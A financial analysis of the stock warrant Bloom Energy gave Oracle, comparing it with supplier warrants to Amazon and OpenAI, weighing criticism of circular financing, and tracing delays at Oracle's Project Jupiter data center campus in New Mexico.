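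The warrant could bind Oracle and Bloom together, because it gave Oracle a financial reason to prefer Bloom while Oracle held it. On April 14, the jump in Bloom's stock added about $150 million to the warrant's intrinsic value, equal to 3.9% of the estimated price of the contracted capacity.

This gain came when investors heard about the order, long before most of the fuel cells were due. Once the stock had risen, Oracle could sell, and later deliveries would not change what it had earned. An incentive like this rewards a customer more for announcing a large order than for carrying it out, which is a problem for Bloom. There is no evidence that Oracle made its announcements to profit from the warrant, and it had ordinary business reasons to make them.

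A longer holding period would have bound Oracle more closely to Bloom. If Oracle had agreed to keep the shares until Bloom had installed all 1.2 gigawatts, a late or cancelled project would probably have reduced their value while Oracle still owned them. Even then, the warrant would have bound the companies only loosely, because much of the stock's movement has nothing to do with Oracle.

### Warrants that customers earn by buying

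Other suppliers have made customers earn most or all of their shares. The chipmaker AMD did so with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Amazon has received similar warrants from Plug Power, which makes fuel cells for forklifts, and from Applied Optoelectronics, which makes optical parts for data centers. The suppliers' regulatory filings give these terms:

| Supplier and customer | Shares | Exercise price | Vested at issue | Conditions for the rest |
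|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug Power and Amazon, April 2017 | 55,286,696 | $1.1893 for the first 34,917,912; later set at $13.81 for the others | 5,819,652, or 11% | Amazon spends up to $600 million |
| Applied Optoelectronics and Amazon, March 2025 | 7,945,399 | $23.6954 | 1,324,233, or 17% | Amazon spends up to $4 billion |
| AMD and OpenAI, October 2025 | 160,000,000 | $0.01 | None | OpenAI deploys up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, and AMD's stock reaches price targets of up to $600 |
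| Bloom and Oracle, April 2026 | 3,531,073 | $113.28 | All | None disclosed |

Plug's warrant to Amazon shows how vesting can reward a customer for continuing to buy. Some shares vested at issue. The next batch vested only as Amazon kept buying, in four equal parts of 7,274,565 shares, one for each $50 million it spent. If Plug's stock stood $1 above the exercise price, each part was worth about $7.3 million, which worked like a rebate of nearly 15% on that $50 million.

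AMD's conditions are stricter. OpenAI had no vested shares at the start, and the first batch vests only once it deploys the first gigawatt of chips. To collect every share, OpenAI must take delivery of the chips and AMD's stock must also rise to set price targets. This protects AMD's other shareholders from giving away the largest batches while their own investment is doing badly.

Even the three warrants that require the customer to earn its shares leave it free to buy elsewhere. Amazon could stop buying at any point and keep the shares that had vested. Plug also gave Walmart, one of Amazon's main competitors, a warrant for the same number of shares in July 2017, so it was using these warrants to win volume from several customers, not to form an exclusive partnership with one.

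Conditions can also hurt the supplier. Plug left the exercise price of Amazon's last 20,368,784 shares open until Amazon had earned the earlier ones. By the time Plug set the price in late 2020, its stock had risen sharply, and each remaining share carried a large accounting cost. On December 31, 2020, Plug waived the remaining spending conditions, and Amazon's unvested shares vested immediately. Plug therefore deducted about $400 million from revenue.

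Plug had sold less than $100 million of products and services in the quarter. It reported revenue of about −$316 million because it deducted the cost of the shares from that quarter's sales instead of spreading it over Amazon's later purchases.

Plug's waiver shows the risk of relying too heavily on vesting, since a supplier can set strict conditions and later give them up. It also shows an advantage of Bloom's simpler warrant. Bloom could fix the warrant's cost when it was issued and spread that cost over deliveries, without having to estimate purchase targets or price later batches. In exchange, Bloom gave up its influence over Oracle's next order.

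### What research on customers' stakes has found

Some evidence suggests that such stakes keep companies together. The main study of them, *Corporate Equity Ownership and the Governance of Product Market Relationships* (Fee, Hadlock and Thomas, 2006), examined more than 10,000 relationships between customers and suppliers. Those in which the customer owned shares in the supplier lasted significantly longer than the others.

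The researchers also found two kinds of reason why customers took stakes: contracts could not cover everything that might go wrong, and suppliers had difficulty raising money from ordinary investors. The first fits Bloom quite well, since no contract can foresee every problem in supplying gigawatts of fuel cells to sites that still need gas and permits. The second fits badly, because Oracle paid nothing for the warrant and Bloom sold $2.2 billion of notes to investors in the same week that it disclosed its promise.

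The main finding may not apply directly to Oracle, for two reasons. First, companies are more likely to buy shares in a supplier they already expect to keep, so the stake may reflect a lasting relationship rather than cause it. Second, a stake can influence a customer only while the customer holds it, and Oracle apparently held its stake for less than two months.

Allen and Phillips (2000), in *Corporate Equity Ownership, Strategic Alliances, and Product Market Relationships*, studied companies in which another company bought a large, long-term block of shares. These companies' stock prices, investment and operating profits rose more when the purchase came with an alliance, joint venture or other business relationship, especially in industries that spend heavily on research. Bloom is in such an industry, but Oracle never held a large, long-term block of its shares.

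A closer comparison is Bloom's earlier deal with SK ecoplant, a South Korean construction and energy company. In October 2021, SK ecoplant committed to buying at least 500 megawatts of Bloom's fuel cells by the end of 2024, and it later acquired about 10% of Bloom. According to Hunterbrook, deliveries stalled after South Korea changed its rules for buying power. In December 2023, the companies announced another 500-megawatt agreement, but about half of it was equipment left over from the first one, and SK ecoplant got three more years to take it.

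So a stake more than ten times the size of Oracle's did not keep SK ecoplant to its schedule. But the companies renegotiated and remained partners, and the partnership was very valuable to Bloom. South Korea has about 682 megawatts of Bloom's fuel cells, around 45% of the worldwide total, and Patel found that nearly all of them came through the partnership.

This is roughly what the 2006 study would predict. SK ecoplant's stake in Bloom accompanied a long relationship and large purchases, but it could not create demand when government policy changed. SK ecoplant sold its last Bloom shares on April 13, 2026, the day Bloom and Oracle announced their larger agreement.

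### The dispute over circular financing

Critics call a deal circular when a supplier helps fund its own sales by giving a customer cash, credit or shares. The supplier can then report higher sales, which may lift its stock. If the customer owns some of that stock, it also gains from the rise. Critics fear that the orders will stop when the funding ends.

Hunterbrook made this criticism of Bloom in its July 2026 report. An affiliated fund was short Bloom's stock, which is a good reason to be careful with the report's predictions and emphasis. But much of its argument about demand uses figures from Bloom's filings, which readers can check.

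Most of the criticism concerns the joint ventures that Bloom and Brookfield formed in August 2025. By the end of the year, the ventures had bought $862.1 million of equipment and services from Bloom, about 43% of Bloom's 2025 revenue. According to Hunterbrook, the partners had still not named the companies that would use the power. The closest thing to a named user was Radiant, a cloud company that Brookfield had created. Radiant plans to fill its data centers with Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia is a leading investor in the Brookfield fund behind both Radiant and the Bloom partnership.

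Hunterbrook therefore argued that Bloom's sales showed Brookfield's willingness to finance fuel cells rather than demand from companies that need electricity. It made a similar point about Bloom's $20 billion backlog, which counts commitments to buy or use Bloom's equipment, whether from financiers or end customers, and includes tax credits Bloom expects the projects to receive. The $14 billion service part covers 5 to 20 years of maintenance, but customers can cancel those contracts each year.

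In a Form 8-K, Bloom said it "categorically rejects the Report's claims regarding the Company's financial results and accounting," as Patel quoted it in Hunterbrook's follow-up report. Hunterbrook's affiliated fund was still short Bloom at the time. Bloom's general denial answers the charge of improper accounting but doesn't show who will use the fuel cells.

Despite this language, the two sides disagree less about the facts than about how much a sale to a partly owned venture reveals about demand. Hunterbrook acknowledged that Bloom had disclosed the joint ventures in its footnotes. It also noted that Bloom's auditor, Deloitte, had listed the accounting for the ventures as a critical audit matter, a label for areas that require especially difficult judgments. The label does not mean that Deloitte found an error.

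Hunterbrook's case weakened somewhat three weeks after its report, when Bloom reported record quarterly revenue, almost none of it from related parties. However, an independent financier had bought some of the equipment.

Oracle's warrant is a much milder case than the joint ventures. Oracle is an independent company, and it did not need Bloom's help to pay for fuel cells. The $626 million of shares it received in May equaled about 2% of its capital expenditures in the quarter that ended in August, which were $28.5 billion according to *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026).

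Bloom gave Oracle shares, and Oracle presumably sold them to other investors, so no cash went from Bloom to Oracle and back. The shares were worth about 16% of the estimated price of the contracted capacity. Oracle had to provide the other 84% or more itself, or get it from a financier that expected Oracle to pay over time. Bloom also deducts the warrant's recorded cost from revenue, so that amount does not inflate its reported sales.

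AMD's warrant could help OpenAI much more than Bloom's could help Oracle. At a share price of $200, all 160 million shares would be worth $32 billion, and OpenAI could sell them or borrow against them to pay for chips. AMD's deal therefore ties the customer to the supplier more tightly, but it is also more circular. Both effects come from letting the customer earn shares with each purchase, which means the supplier helps fund each purchase. Bloom gave Oracle one payment up front, which avoided some of the circularity but also removed most of what would have tied Oracle to Bloom.

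Hunterbrook's remaining point, that Oracle profited from the news of its own order, is harder to dismiss. Investors who treated the announcement as a neutral customer's assessment of Bloom should have taken Oracle's profit into account. But that profit was small compared with the cost of 1.2 gigawatts of fuel cells, so Oracle is unlikely to have ordered them mainly to make money on the stock.

### The case for an ordinary discount

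The warrant makes more sense if Bloom meant it as a price cut for an early, very large customer. Companies often give better terms to the first big buyer of a new product, because that buyer takes more risk and makes later sales easier. Aircraft manufacturers do this for the first airlines to order a new model.

Oracle was taking a risk of this kind. According to Patel, the largest single sites Bloom had disclosed were two 40-megawatt plants in South Korea. Oracle was planning one campus about 60 times as large. If the project worked, Bloom would have proof that it could power a huge data center, which would be very valuable when it approached other hyperscalers.

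Paying in stock also suited Bloom because a cash discount of $324 million would have used money the company needed for its factories. The warrant would have cost other shareholders nothing if the stock had stayed below $113.28 until the warrant expired.

The long wait for the warrant may explain why Bloom did not require Oracle to buy anything for it to vest. If Bloom held the warrant back until Oracle had signed the master services agreement in March, it would not have needed a purchase condition for any orders Oracle had placed by then.

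This explanation does not cover the remaining 1.6 gigawatts. If Bloom wanted to encourage those orders, it could have let half the warrant vest immediately and the other half as Oracle ordered more.

Because Oracle received everything at the beginning, the warrant was more like a signing bonus than a volume discount. A signing bonus can be a sensible way to persuade someone to take a job, even though it does little to keep them there for years. Many employers require new staff to repay the bonus if they leave early, but Bloom disclosed no similar duty for Oracle.

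Cancellation charges would bind a customer more directly than the warrant does. The American utility AEP has a $2.65 billion fuel cell deal with Bloom, apparently for a data center in Wyoming, and an unnamed hyperscaler has backed the order. According to Hunterbrook, the hyperscaler can withdraw, but AEP could make it pay roughly 110% of the money already spent on the fuel cells. If AEP had spent the full amount, withdrawing would cost the hyperscaler about $2.9 billion.

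Even with that arrangement, the project fell behind, and AEP moved its deployment target from the end of 2028 to no later than 2030. But the charge gives the hyperscaler a strong reason to find another use for the equipment. Oracle's unpublished contracts with Bloom may have similar charges, which would matter far more than the warrant.

### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is the best test of the relationship between Oracle and Bloom. The planned $165 billion campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, would house computing equipment for OpenAI. In April 2026, Oracle announced that up to 2.45 gigawatts of Bloom's fuel cells would supply all of the campus's power, replacing the gas turbines and diesel generators in the earlier plan.

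Jupiter's full allowance of 2.45 gigawatts is 87.5% of the 2.8 gigawatts in the master services agreement. At Jefferies' estimated price, the equipment would cost about $7.8 billion. If Jupiter used all of it, only 0.35 gigawatts would remain for Oracle's other sites, and at least 0.85 of the 1.2 gigawatts under contract would have to go to Jupiter. The companies have not published how the capacity is divided among sites. Some of the contracted fuel cells must have been for other sites, because Bloom was already installing them in April and work on Jupiter's power plant had not begun by October.

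The campus has had trouble with both its gas supply and its air quality permit. Energy Transfer, a Texas company, wants to build a natural gas pipeline of nearly 18 miles to the site, partly across land that New Mexico holds in trust. In July, the state's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, rejected the route for a second time, citing environmental concerns and the small revenue it would bring (D'Ammassa, 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*). By August, the expected date for the pipeline had slipped to February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*).

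The federal government must also approve the pipeline. In October, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the federal energy regulator's review "inadequate", according to *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review of proposed Project Jupiter gas* (Bowling, 2026). The earlier plan for gas turbines would also have needed a gas supply, so choosing Bloom did not create this problem.

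The permit has also been slow. New Mexico's environment department decided in early July to hold a public hearing. In August, the state's supreme court paused the process after opponents argued that a hearing made no sense before the pipeline had approval. The developers asked to restart part of the process, but the court unanimously refused on September 1 (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request*). Later that month, the court rejected two challenges to the project and allowed permitting to resume (KSFR, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges*).

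#### The force majeure notice

On September 24, news broke that Oracle had sent a force majeure notice over delays in getting energy to the site. Oracle sent it to the campus's developer, a subsidiary of the investment company Blue Owl, and not to Bloom.

The power supply caused the problem, and Bloom is the power supplier, but the notice concerned what Oracle, the campus's main tenant, would owe the developer. Wheatley explained that Oracle was trying to delay payments if the campus missed its 2028 target date, not to leave the project. The notice therefore did not cancel or suspend any order for fuel cells.

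Oracle said the project remained on schedule and that it was "fully committed to New Mexico". Blue Owl said the notice did not change the financial commitments to the project. Both companies had an interest in reassuring investors. Oracle's confidence about the schedule seems slightly at odds with a notice protecting it against delay, though a company can expect to finish on time and still want legal protection in case it doesn't.

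The notice is still bad news for Bloom. Fuel cells cannot power the campus without gas, and Oracle has less reason to hurry their delivery if the buildings will not be ready. In May, the research firm SemiAnalysis moved its estimate for first power at Jupiter from 2027 to 2029. A lawyer for the New Mexico Environmental Law Center told Hunterbrook that the early to mid-2030s were more likely, but her organization has sued to stop the project, so SemiAnalysis' estimate is probably more reliable.

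*Bloom Energy (NYSE: BE) CEO Dismisses Oracle Force Majeure Fears* (Scott, 2026) reports that Sridhar answered investors' concerns in an interview with Bloomberg TV. He argued that Bloom could redirect trucks carrying its fuel cells to another site. He added that some projects would always run late, but that Bloom had enough projects to remain confident in its forecasts. He repeated the company's guidance for 2026 and 2027.

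The argument is somewhat persuasive. A fuel cell system consists of many similar units, which are much easier to move than a large power station. Bloom's other projects also seem to have kept it busy. The company reported $1.24 billion of revenue for the third quarter, although *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (Gentin, 2026) reported on October 19 that construction of Jupiter's power plant had not started. Bloom can record a sale before installation, so some of that revenue may still have come from equipment meant for Jupiter.

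Bloom could redirect a few truckloads of fuel cells much more easily than it could find other sites for 2.45 gigawatts. That is more than its factories could produce in a year, even at the two gigawatts of annual capacity it planned to have by December 2026. Each new site would need its own gas supply, permits and customer. Bloom could manage this if other hyperscalers were waiting for equipment, but a general slowdown in data center construction would leave it with fewer places to send the fuel cells.

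Sridhar's reply also weakens the idea that the two companies depend on each other. If Bloom can easily sell Jupiter's fuel cells to someone else, it doesn't need Oracle to finish the campus. Oracle may find it harder to replace Bloom there. It withdrew an earlier permit application before it adopted the fuel cells, and another change of technology would probably mean more engineering and another application.

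#### What a conditional warrant would have changed

Jupiter's delays show what Bloom gave up by letting the whole warrant vest at once. Suppose the warrant had lasted for several years and vested evenly as Oracle installed the full 2.8 gigawatts. Jupiter's share would have been about 3.09 million shares. Bloom's stock closed at $277.58 on October 1, so their intrinsic value would have been:

($277.58 − $113.28) × 3,089,689 = $508 million

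With a conditional warrant, Oracle would have gained $508 million by finishing the power plant, which would have been a real reason to press for the permit and keep Bloom as the supplier. The warrant would not have moved the pipeline across state land or made the court act faster, and $508 million is small compared with a $165 billion campus. It would have helped Bloom most if Oracle were free to choose between Bloom's fuel cells and another technology, and much less against a delay that neither company could control.

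Oracle has kept spending money on the site without that incentive. In October it announced that it had awarded more than $994 million in contracts in New Mexico, according to *Oracle awards nearly $1 billion in contracts to New Mexico businesses* (Lopez, 2026). Oracle has a reason to get power to the buildings it has already spent money on, though some of them could in principle use another source.

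#### The position in December

The permit became less certain in November. Gentin (2026) reported on November 5, in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter air quality*, that state officials and the developers had asked to delay the public hearing. It was the first time the developers had wanted to slow the process, and the finished buildings still had no power.

Salas had earlier reported that a final decision on the permit was due by November 23, but a later hearing would make that date hard to meet. Even with a favorable decision, the fuel cells could not have started in December, because the pipeline was not due until February 2027 at the earliest. Oracle remained publicly committed to the campus and to its 2028 target. Oracle had sent its September notice only to the developer, so its contracts with Bloom remained in place.
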